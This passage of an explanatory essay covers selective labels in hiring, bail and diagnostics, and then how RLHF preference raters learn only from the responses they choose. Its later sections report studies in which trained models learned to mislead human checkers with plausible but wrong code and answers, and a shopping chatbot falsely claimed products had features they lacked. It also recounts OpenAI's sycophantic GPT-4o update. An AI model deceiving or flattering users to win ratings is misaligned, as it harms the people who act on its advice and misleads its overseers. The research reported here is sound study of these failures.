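The employer could instead draw 20 names at random from the 70 and hire those people too. Suppose 14 of them, or 70%, do well. His chosen hires then have an advantage of 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13, so the true advantage could plausibly be anything from −15 to +35 points. He can now rule out a very large advantage, but he still doesn't know whether he has any skill.

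If 80% of the people he hired did well and 70% of the people he rejected would have, he would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 random hires a year, that would take more than 14 years. If only 30% of the people he rejected would have done well, about 15 in each group would be enough.

When an employer chooses well, each random hire is more likely to add a failure, but he needs far fewer random hires to find out how well he chooses, so he can end up with fewer extra failures. If his chosen hires succeed 80% of the time and random hires succeed 70% of the time, he needs 290 random hires and should expect 29 extra failures. If random hires succeed only 30% of the time, he needs 15 and should expect seven or eight extra failures.

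People admitted by lottery need the same mentors as everyone else, and their managers shouldn't know who was admitted that way. Otherwise the comparison will include the effect of treating the two groups differently.

To make fewer bad hires, an employer can hold the lottery only among applicants who just missed the cutoff. This shows whether the cutoff is in the right place but gives little information about people far below it. Alternatively, he can include everyone below the cutoff but give applicants who look weaker a smaller chance. If he hires one in two of the near misses and one in ten of the rest, he can estimate how the whole group would have done by counting each near miss he hires as two people and each of the others as ten. The estimate will then depend heavily on how a few of the weaker applicants turn out.

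A lottery gives rejected applicants a chance they would not have had. But if the number of jobs is fixed, someone the employer preferred will lose a place. That person's complaint is weak if the employer's judgment has no validity and stronger if it is accurate, and the employer can't know which is true before running the lottery.

Lotteries suit decisions where failures do little damage, can be reversed, and mainly affect whoever runs the experiment. A bad hire mostly costs the firm money, but a judge who released defendants by lottery could put strangers in danger.

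### Following rejected cases elsewhere

Sometimes another organisation accepts cases that the expert rejected, and their outcomes can be followed. If a rival company drills at a site the geologist turned down, its results show how much oil she would have found there. Following rejected cases is a good substitute for an experiment when the outcome doesn't depend on who accepts the case and most rejected cases are accepted elsewhere.

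Job applicants meet these conditions only partly. Suppose 40 of the 70 find similar work elsewhere and 30 of them do well. If success there means the same as success at his firm, between 30 and 60 of the 70 (43% to 86%) could have done the job, depending on the 30 applicants whose outcomes he still doesn't know. His hires' advantage is then between −6 and +37 percentage points, a much narrower range than before, and he got it without hiring anyone. He should not apply the 75% success rate of the 40 who found work to all 70, because other employers selected those 40.

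### Lenient and strict judges

Following rejected cases doesn't work for bail, because when an American judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble. Statisticians call data like these selective labels, meaning that a past decision determined whether anyone recorded the outcome (the label). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that people who want to test a replacement for a decision system usually have only data collected under the old one.

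*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases by rota, so that a lenient judge and a strict one each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 70. To test an algorithm, an analyst uses it to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, removes the 20 riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 70 missed court or committed a new crime.

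| | Released | Released and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 11 |
| Lenient judge's cases, minus 20 drawn at random | 70 | 14 |
| Lenient judge's cases, minus the algorithm's 20 riskiest | 70 | 8 |

The lenient judge really did release all 70 people in the last row, so the analyst knows how each of them turned out. The strict judge does better than someone who detained 20 more people at random, but not as well as the algorithm. (In practice, an analyst would need thousands of cases, because differences this small could easily be due to chance.)

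Contraction assumes that the judges receive similar cases and affect the outcome only by releasing or detaining people. If the strict judge also orders closer supervision, she may prevent some failures that way. The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judge's ten detentions, even though it might have released some of those people. Contraction can't test a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

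The quality of the comparison also depends on how failure is defined. A judge mainly concerned with violent crime may reasonably rank people for detention differently from an algorithm that counts every missed court date as a failure.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025) write in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the 2017 paper and a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) both used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

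Economists have used the assignment of judges to answer other questions about bail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used it to study whether algorithms discriminate, which is hard to measure when only released defendants have outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Hoffman and colleagues found a similar pattern among managers who overruled a hiring test.

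### Information that judges see and records omit

Judges see things that aren't recorded, so the simpler method of comparing each detained defendant with released ones of the same age, charge and criminal record can mislead. Suppose 100 young defendants have the same charge and record, and 50 of them have family in court. If released, 10% of those 50 would fail, compared with 60% of the others. A judge who notices this releases the 50 with family and detains the rest. Based on the released defendants, we would expect 10% of the detained ones to fail, when in fact 60% would.

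The records then show 50 releases and 5 failures. An analyst who assumes that the detained defendants resemble the released ones will put the risk for young defendants at 10%, when it is 35%. Weighting the data by age and charge doesn't help, because all 100 look the same in the records. An algorithm trained on these records might recommend releasing all 100 defendants.

Comparing judges avoids this mistake because random assignment gives lenient and strict judges equal shares of defendants with family in court. Chen and colleagues treat this assignment as a natural experiment, in which getting a more lenient judge raises a defendant's chance of release. They show how much an analyst can learn from it with and without further assumptions.

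Without further assumptions, each judge's results provide bounds on the base rate, the share of all defendants who would fail if released. The analyst can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The lenient judge's results put the base rate between 18% and 28%, and the strict judge's put it between 11% and 41%. The strict judge's results don't narrow the range here, because hers contains the lenient judge's. They would narrow it if she had released enough people whom the lenient judge detained. If two judges' ranges didn't overlap, and chance couldn't explain it, then the judges had not received similar cases or some other assumption was wrong.

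To get a single figure instead of a range, an analyst can divide the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

(18 − 11) / (90 − 70) = 35%

This is the failure rate of the additional people the lenient judge releases, if she releases everyone the strict judge would. It is also the failure rate of all defendants if the gap between the two judges' release rates is no larger for risky defendants than for safe ones. That second assumption can't hold in this example, because 35% is outside the range of 18% to 28%. The strict judge has some skill, so the additional people she detains are riskier than average. Chen and colleagues warn that the assumption is often implausible, and skilled judges are one reason why.

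They also use the bounds to train a classifier that keeps its errors low in the worst case the data allow. A group of loan applicants with a repayment rate between 60% and 90% counts twice as much in training as one with a rate between 30% and 90%, because most of the second group might default. They tested this on 10,459 home loans by simulating ten loan officers and hiding the outcomes of the loans those officers turned down. The classifier trained on bounds predicted repayment better than one trained on single estimates, even when the assumption behind the single estimates was true. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because ratios like the one above are hard to estimate precisely. Every loan in the data had actually been approved, so the test doesn't show how the method performs with applicants whom real officers reject.

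### Treating expert agreement as an outcome

Some cases are of a kind that no judge accepts, so their outcomes are never observed. If judges accept one in ten cases of a kind, an analyst can count each accepted case ten times to represent them all, but this is impossible if judges accept none. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such cases are common, because experts never accept the cases they find easiest to reject. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

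One proposed method uses the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. An analyst first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that a case was accepted, the analyst records the outcome the experts presumably expected. Weighting then corrects for the remaining differences between accepted and rejected cases, provided the records contain everything relevant.

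De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The researchers knew this outcome only for investigated cases. Adding the workers' agreement did not change overall accuracy, probably because the workers were rarely nearly certain to reject a case. It helped a great deal in a second test with partly simulated data, but the researchers had designed that data so that confident rejections were correct.

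De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) present a fuller version of the method in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that observed data alone can't show whether they do. They also found cases that workers consistently treated as high risk but that a model predicting removal from home did not. A family may need help without the child having to leave, so the workers' agreement can contain information that the recorded outcome lacks.

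The method is reasonable for building a tool to support experts whose judgment is already known to be good, but it is useless for checking whether their judgment is good. An employer who records all 70 rejected applicants as failures makes the same mistake as one who remembers them as failures, and his judgment will appear as valid as his data allow.

### Inferring missing labels

Hospital databases often count patients without a test result as healthy, which is an even cruder assumption. Suppose 20% of both men and women with certain symptoms have a disease, and doctors test half of the men but a quarter of the women. Out of 100 men and 100 women, the records will show about ten ill men and five ill women. A model trained on these records will rate men as twice as likely as women to be ill and may recommend testing even fewer women.

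Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, estimate the probability that each untested patient is ill instead of assuming they are not. Their algorithm makes the first estimates with a model trained only on tested patients. It then retrains the model on the real results and the estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. To offset the bias in the records, it lowers the estimates most for the kinds of patient that doctors test most often. In simulations and on a sepsis task that used hospital data, the algorithm reduced the gap in accuracy between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients overall.

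The method assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict the disease. This assumption would fail if doctors chose whom to test partly from unrecorded signs, such as a patient looking grey or describing the pain in a worrying way. The method also can't recover outcomes for kinds of patient whom nobody tests.

### When only some patients get the definitive test

Selective testing can make a diagnostic test look better or worse than it is. Suppose a quick test is positive for 80 of 100 ill patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones. Doctors then order a definitive test for 90% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative. Of the 74 ill patients who get the definitive test, 72 had a positive quick test, so the quick test seems to detect 97% of cases instead of 80%. Of the 162 healthy patients who get it, 81 had a positive quick test, so the false alarm rate seems to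 be 50% instead of 10%.

This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes analysed it in a 1983 paper. It is easy to correct if doctors used only the quick test to decide which patients to verify. Counting each verified negative ten times and each verified positive 10/9 times restores the true figures. But this correction also fails if doctors used information that nobody recorded.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how serious the problem can be, using models that predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart and includes heart attacks. Doctors confirm it by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do for only a small share of patients. Some forms show up clearly on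 an ECG, but others can occur when the ECG looks normal.

In a made-up example, 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG and 1,000 have a normal one. In each group, 50 patients have a form of the disease that an ECG can't detect. Another 200 in the abnormal group have a form that it can detect. Doctors test most patients with an abnormal ECG, but they test those with a normal one mainly when other signs worry them.

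| Share with the disease | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Tested | 45 of 100 (45%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Untested | 5 of 900 (0.6%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

A model trained only on the ECGs and test results of tested patients will correctly learn that, among those patients, a normal ECG means higher risk. If it is then applied to untested patients, it will rank them by risk in reverse order.

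Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in data from an American emergency department. They trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Among these patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Untested patients had no diagnosis to predict, so the researchers checked whether they had a major cardiac event within 30 days. For this outcome, the AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, so patients with lower predicted risk were more likely to have an event.

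The researchers also trained models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone the invasive test, and applied them to the American patients. Models that predicted types of heart attack had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients. A model that predicted unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. Among untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth it rated lowest had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated highest.

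The change of outcome may explain part of this reversal. Major cardiac events can happen for reasons other than a missed diagnosis, and the unstable angina model also did worse than chance at predicting them among patients who had been catheterised (AUC 0.40). But a reversal also appeared in a simulation where the outcome stayed the same, though only when doctors tested selectively and an ECG could not detect some of the cases.

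In that simulation, weighting patients by how likely someone with their ECG was to be tested left the AUC at 0.38. Adding the clinical signs behind the doctors' decisions to the weighting raised it to 0.64. A model trained to predict only the form of disease that an ECG can detect ranked patients equally well. A hospital can weight by clinical signs only if it recorded why doctors ordered each test, and it can train on the detectable form only if its diagnoses distinguish the two forms.

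Neither remedy reveals which untested patients had the form that ECGs can't detect, because nobody did the test that would have found it. A hospital has to test some people it would normally send home, or at least follow them up, to learn how many such patients it misses.

### Choosing cases in order to learn

An analyst working from old records is limited to the outcomes they contain, but someone who is still making decisions can accept some cases partly to learn how they turn out. Computer scientists study this as the apple tasting problem, in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by accepting it. The learner can therefore discover that it was wrong to accept an apple but not that it was wrong to reject one, as in the hot stove effect.

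A test is worth more when the learner has more decisions ahead. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that all apples of a certain variety are good and a 60% chance that they are all bad. A good apple is worth +1 and a bad one −1. If she has only one apple to decide on, she should reject it, because tasting it has an expected value of −0.2. If she has *n* apples, she can taste one and accept the rest only if it is good, which has an expected value of 0.4*n* − 0.6. For ten apples that is 3.4, compared with zero if she rejects them all.

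An employer can apply the same idea by giving a bonus to candidates he knows little about. Suppose 80 of 100 past hires from university A did well, and 3 of 4 from university B. If he goes by the averages, he will always prefer A. If he instead adds 0.5/√*n* to each average, where *n* is the number of people he has hired from that university, A scores 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85 and B scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00, so he hires from B. If B's graduates keep succeeding 75% of the time, B's score will fall to 0.85, the same as A's, once he has hired 25 in total, and he will go back mainly to A. If they do better than A's, he will have found a source of good employees he would otherwise have ignored.

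The economists Li, Raymond and Bergman have studied hiring algorithms that favour candidates whose quality is uncertain. Such an algorithm tends to help applicants from groups the firm has rarely hired, since it has the least data on them. It can do this without data on anyone's group, because an unusual combination of qualifications also makes a candidate's quality uncertain.

Exploration usually leads to fewer bad choices than a lottery because it stops trying options that clearly don't work. For the same reason, the plain averages it produces tend to be too low. A lottery is better for an employer who wants to audit his past judgment, while exploration is better for one who mainly wants to hire better people. Either employer will learn little if he fills one post a year and waits another year for each result.

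| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | None | Number of cases accepted, rejected and successful | The range is too wide to be useful |
| Random acceptance | Lottery cases get the same treatment as chosen ones | Outcomes for enough lottery cases, often hundreds | Too few cases, or failures that harm other people |
| Following rejected cases elsewhere | Success elsewhere means the same as success here | Outcomes from other organisations | Other organisations also select |
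| Lenient and strict judges | Judges get similar cases and affect outcomes only by accepting or rejecting | Many decisions by judges who differ in leniency | No outcomes for cases that every judge rejects |
| Single estimate from several judges | Judges differ no more over risky cases than over safe ones | The same | Skilled judges violate the assumption |
| Expert agreement | Experts who agree are right | Past decisions and case records | Shared mistakes become data |
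| Inferring missing labels | The records contain everything relevant | Records for all cases and outcomes for some of every kind | Experts used unrecorded information |
| Exploration | Future cases will resemble present ones | Repeated decisions with fairly quick outcomes | Slow results or costly failures |

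## Whether preference raters can learn from the responses they chose

Employers usually can't find out how the applicants they reject would have performed, because those applicants go elsewhere. Someone who chooses between two answers from an AI chatbot could still try the rejected one, since it stays on the screen. But most people probably follow only the answer they prefer, so they too learn only how their choice turns out. Companies use these choices to train chatbots, so a mistaken preference can affect what a chatbot later tells other people.

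### How choices train a language model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes a response to a prompt. A language model is a policy, meaning a rule that maps a situation (here, the prompt) to an action (the response). A policy can be random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, then show pairs of its responses to preference raters, who say which response in each pair is better.

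Raters can't judge everything the model writes, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the standard method, which gives each response a score. If responses A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, the scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Developers then adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. (Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices.)

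The scores depend on how much raters like the responses when they read them, so sound and unsound advice get the same score if they appeal to raters equally. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often also train models on data they generate from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central role.

### What raters find out afterwards

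| | Outcome of the chosen response | Outcome of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater who compares advice | Unknown | Unknown |
| User who follows one response | Often known | Unknown |
| Programmer who runs both programs | Known | Known |

A paid rater typically judges a pair of responses and moves on to the next without seeing any outcomes, so good outcomes can't make her overconfident. She may still feel sure of her judgment, as some student interviewers did after hearing random answers.

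Users are more like employers. On the public website Chatbot Arena, they submit a prompt, read responses from two models and say which is better. Some presumably then use the response they preferred. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Someone who chose between two responses and followed one would not learn what would have happened if they had followed the other.

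A programmer who asks for code can run both programs, but this shows only how they handle the inputs she tries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this limitation can matter. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above.) In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes per program to run it, write their own tests and decide whether it was correct.

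On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. One of the later programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

The researchers found the same pattern when 35 people had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models were small and are now several years old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Models that the researchers trained on whether the answer was really correct misled people far less often.

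### Seventy good outcomes out of a hundred

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with 100 problems at work. For each problem, she reads two responses and follows the one she prefers, and the chosen response works 70 times. The rejected responses might have worked 50 times, or 85 times.

| | If 50 rejected responses would have worked | If 85 would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes she sees | 70 | 70 |
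| Good outcomes she could expect from tossing a coin | 60 | 77.5 |
| What her choices gained | +10 | −7.5 |

The rater's experience is the same whichever column is true. She has some skill if it is the first, but if it is the second, she would have done better by following the response she liked less.

Because she follows exactly half of the responses she reads, the base rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. As with the employer's applicants, more cases won't narrow that range. Reading the rejected responses carefully helps only if she can tell good advice from bad, which is what she is trying to find out.

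She could learn more if, after she marks her favourite, the chatbot sometimes tossed a coin to decide which response she follows. If 70% of her favourites work out and 50% of the other responses do, she would need about 90 outcomes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 85% of the others work out instead, she would need about 120 from each. One user might take years to collect that many. A company could collect them quickly from many users if it found out whether the advice worked. Few people would agree to toss a coin over medical advice, so the method suits recipes and spreadsheet formulas better.

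Trying both responses is more efficient when possible. A cook can make both versions of a sauce and compare them the same evening, but someone deciding whether to resign can't try both options.

A company could also compare people who chose differently on similar prompts. If some users follow short recipes and others follow long ones, the company can see how each kind turns out. But experienced cooks may prefer short recipes and do well with any recipe, so short recipes would look better than they are. The comparison also requires people to disagree, and they mostly agree about some features. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), earlier research has found that people prefer responses that agree with them and overrate the accuracy of assertive ones, and that models trained to mimic human judgments favour longer responses. If nearly everyone rejects blunt responses,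 hardly anyone learns how well they would have worked.

### Can raters generalise?

The user might reply that she doesn't need to follow the rejected responses, because she has followed others like them. This is sometimes a good answer, for example if responses with specific steps work out 80% of the time, general advice works out 55% of the time, and she has followed plenty of both.

| | Specific steps | General advice | Responses that work out |
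|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen responses | 60 | 40 | 48 + 22 = 70 |
| 100 rejected responses | 20 | 80 | 16 + 44 = 60 |

She can estimate that 60% of the responses she rejected would have worked, even though she followed none of them. The estimate is right if the rejected responses were as good as the chosen responses of the same kind. If she can also tell good general advice from bad, the general advice she rejected was worse than the general advice she followed, and 60% is too high.

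Sometimes one outcome shows whether each response was right. For example, if the two responses disagree about whether a train runs on Sundays, the rater can find out which is correct by going to the station on a Sunday.

The reply fails if there is a kind of response she always rejects. Suppose 40 of her 100 rejected responses told her that her plan was a mistake, and she has never followed advice of that kind. The other 60 resemble responses she has followed, and she correctly estimates that 36 of them would have worked. Any number of the 40 might have worked, so the total is between 36 and 76, and she can't tell whether it is above or below 70.

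A rater who has only chosen responses that raised mild doubts or none might find that those with mild doubts worked out more often, and infer that blunt criticism would perhaps work out more often still. But a response might be blunt because the model misinterpreted her plan. The doubts she acted on were also presumably the ones she found convincing, so they may have been better than the rest. She would learn more from trying blunt advice a few times than from following milder advice for many more years.

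The rater has little reason to try blunt advice, though. It will seem unlikely to help if she remembers rejected advice as wrong, as constructivist coding predicts, or if following blunt advice once turned out badly for her, as in the hot stove effect. Even if she follows such advice and drops a bad plan, she won't see the failure she avoided.

### When training removes the rejected kind

Training on preferences makes a model less likely to produce the kinds of responses that raters reject, whereas an employer who avoids graduates of one university doesn't stop the university from producing them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this stage of training makes a model more likely to produce responses that score highly on the company's reward signals and less likely to produce those that score lower.

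Suppose a model writes reassuring and blunt responses equally often, and users choose the reassuring one 80% of the time when shown one of each. Each round of training multiplies the odds of a reassuring response by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference between the two responses' scores and *β* is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With a difference of 1.39 and a *β* of 1, the odds are multiplied by four. If the company repeats this with new user choices each round, and penalizes changes relative to the latest model, the share of blunt responses falls quickly.

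| Rounds of training | Share of responses that are blunt | Pairs in which both are blunt | Blunt responses that users follow, per 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 350 |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.3% | 26 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 6 |

At the start, users follow a blunt response in about a third of cases, often because both responses are blunt and they have to pick one. After three rounds they follow one less than 1% of the time, although their preferences haven't changed. By then even users who like blunt advice rarely get the chance to choose it. If blunt advice works out more often, few users will be able to learn that from experience. With a *β* of 0.5, the odds would change by a factor of 16 each round, and blunt responses would almost vanish after two rounds.

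In real training, developers can slow or reverse this loop by rewarding accuracy, adding examples of candid advice or following written guidelines. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to, for example, confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for the user. They then had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from more responses did not substantially change the share of chosen responses that went along with the user.

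### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, which probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and the company published no figures for how much each change contributed.

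User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. Most of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the users had reacted positively. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, including further user feedback, that something was wrong, and it began a full rollback on Monday.

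OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Someone who clicks thumbs-up right after reading advice can't yet know whether it will work. But the episode isn't a clear example of selective feedback. Users were mostly rating single responses, and OpenAI didn't report what happened to people who followed the model's advice. The company could also correct the model within a week, because people noticed the flattery itself without having to wait for its consequences.

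Long-term satisfaction would be a better signal than an immediate click, but it still reflects only the results of advice people followed. A user who took the job a chatbot recommended and is happy with it a year later doesn't know how the job they turned down would have gone.

### Do raters improve with experience?

People can learn whether to trust a chatbot if they find out when it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for one of the answers. On the first four, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group.

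In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. When the chatbot that was always wrong disagreed with students, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The researchers chose the fifth question because the student had been unsure of the answer. On that question, students accepted the previously wrong chatbot's answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% for the chatbot that had always been right.

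In their summary of four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, people followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed helpful chatbots 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so they had not learned which kind to trust.

The study is encouraging for raters who get full feedback, but it didn't test selective feedback. Each question had only two possible answers, so learning which was right always showed students how both options would have turned out. Students were also deciding whether to trust an adviser rather than choosing between two pieces of advice.

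Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about ratings after people have acted. They analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, and used an AI classifier to flag those in which the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users rated the flagged interactions more favourably than average. But ratings were much lower than average when the conversation showed that users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

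Users may mark down bad advice once they recognise its consequences, which people with false beliefs may often fail to do. But the classifier often identified the first group by their expressed regret, so their low ratings are hardly surprising. The researchers also lacked data on how the same users would have rated a different response. Their results can't show whether users became better judges of the next piece of advice.

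No study seems to have followed preference raters who learn the consequences only of the responses they choose. A simple study would give three groups of raters the same pairs of responses to practical problems with known outcomes. The first group would learn the outcome of only the response they chose, the second would learn both outcomes, and the third would learn neither. The study would then measure accuracy and confidence on new pairs, with separate scores for the kinds of response that raters had tended to reject. An overall score might not show the harm from selective feedback, as it would not have in the BeanFest experiments.

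The third group matters because raters may change for other reasons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes but does not show that raters under sustained psychological strain increasingly favour responses that validate the user. If this is right, experience could make some raters worse.

Until someone runs such a study, the claim that users become overconfident in their choices rests on formal models and on evidence about interviewers, clinicians and students in experiments. The same arithmetic applies to users, since a user who sees only one outcome is missing the same data as an employer, but the psychology may differ. A user who asks for a recipe sees the result within hours, while an employer waits a year. Users also have less reason than professional interviewers to think of themselves as expert judges, and may credit the chatbot for a good result.

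### Rating after simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues tried to show raters the consequences of each response before asking for a rating. In their method, RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model predicts what a user would do after each response and what would happen next. The rater then compares the responses with both predicted outcomes in view. If the predictions are good, raters can learn the outcome of the response they reject as well as the one they choose.

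They tested it with chatbots that helped customers choose among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customers and raters, and the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. They scored each customer 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

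Training one chatbot on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average result was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the raters saw simulated outcomes before rating, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average result was 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

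| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one misled many of its customers. This is strong evidence that ratings can improve when people see the consequences. But each person took part in only one shopping scenario, so it doesn't show that raters learn.

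The feedback was also still selective, because people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly told customers that no product would suit them, they would miss a good purchase and never find out.

Liang and colleagues report a failure of this sort from training. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three on offer had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one. A customer who bought it would find that it had the right racks and be satisfied, without knowing they had paid $180 too much. The rater would have to see the features and prices of all three products to catch this. The researchers also tested this full hindsight and found that satisfaction then closely matched real results.

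### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes matter less than one might expect. If the simulator predicts outcomes without reading the chatbot's sales talk, the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by making false promises. They also replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training. Its predictions were less accurate, but the average result was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

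This answers one objection, but a simulator's errors can also favour one kind of advice. Suppose reassuring advice really works 70% of the time and blunt advice 85%.

| | Reassuring advice | Blunt advice | Raters would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 70% | 85% | Blunt |
| Simulator overrates both by 10 points | 80% | 95% | Blunt |
| Simulator overrates one and underrates the other by 10 points | 80% | 75% | Reassuring |

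The error in the second row does not harm the ranking. In the third row, raters who carefully follow the simulated outcomes will train the model to give worse advice. This can happen without anyone deceiving the raters, because training favours whatever the simulator overrates.

Such errors are likely if developers build the simulator from the experiences of past users. If those users almost never followed blunt advice, the simulator has to extrapolate from little evidence about it, as they did. It is easy to predict from a product description whether a dishwasher has adjustable racks, but much harder to predict whether someone will be happier after leaving a job. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events may need more elaborate simulations. They also compared their simulated raters with people in ten shopping scenarios, and most people agreed with the simulation in every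 one. That is reassuring about shopping, but it is compatible with majority agreement in as few as about 69% of such scenarios.

Developers can also damage an accurate simulator by training it on preferences. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted the outcomes of physical actions. Its hazard probabilities were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. After further training on the choices of a truthful judge, it assigned 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that never occur, which would have led a planner to reject safe actions. Training on the outcomes instead kept this error to 1.4 points or less. The experiment doesn't measure how often such damage occurs, but it gives developers who want a reliable simulator good reason to train it on outcomes.

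The developer also needs some real outcomes for the kind of advice users usually reject. If the simulator predicts that blunt advice will work 85% of the time and the true figure is 70%, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the error with outcomes from about 50 people who followed such advice. Those people should be randomly assigned the blunt response, because the few who would choose it themselves may be unusually good at using it.

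## How to estimate from logged data what other responses would have done

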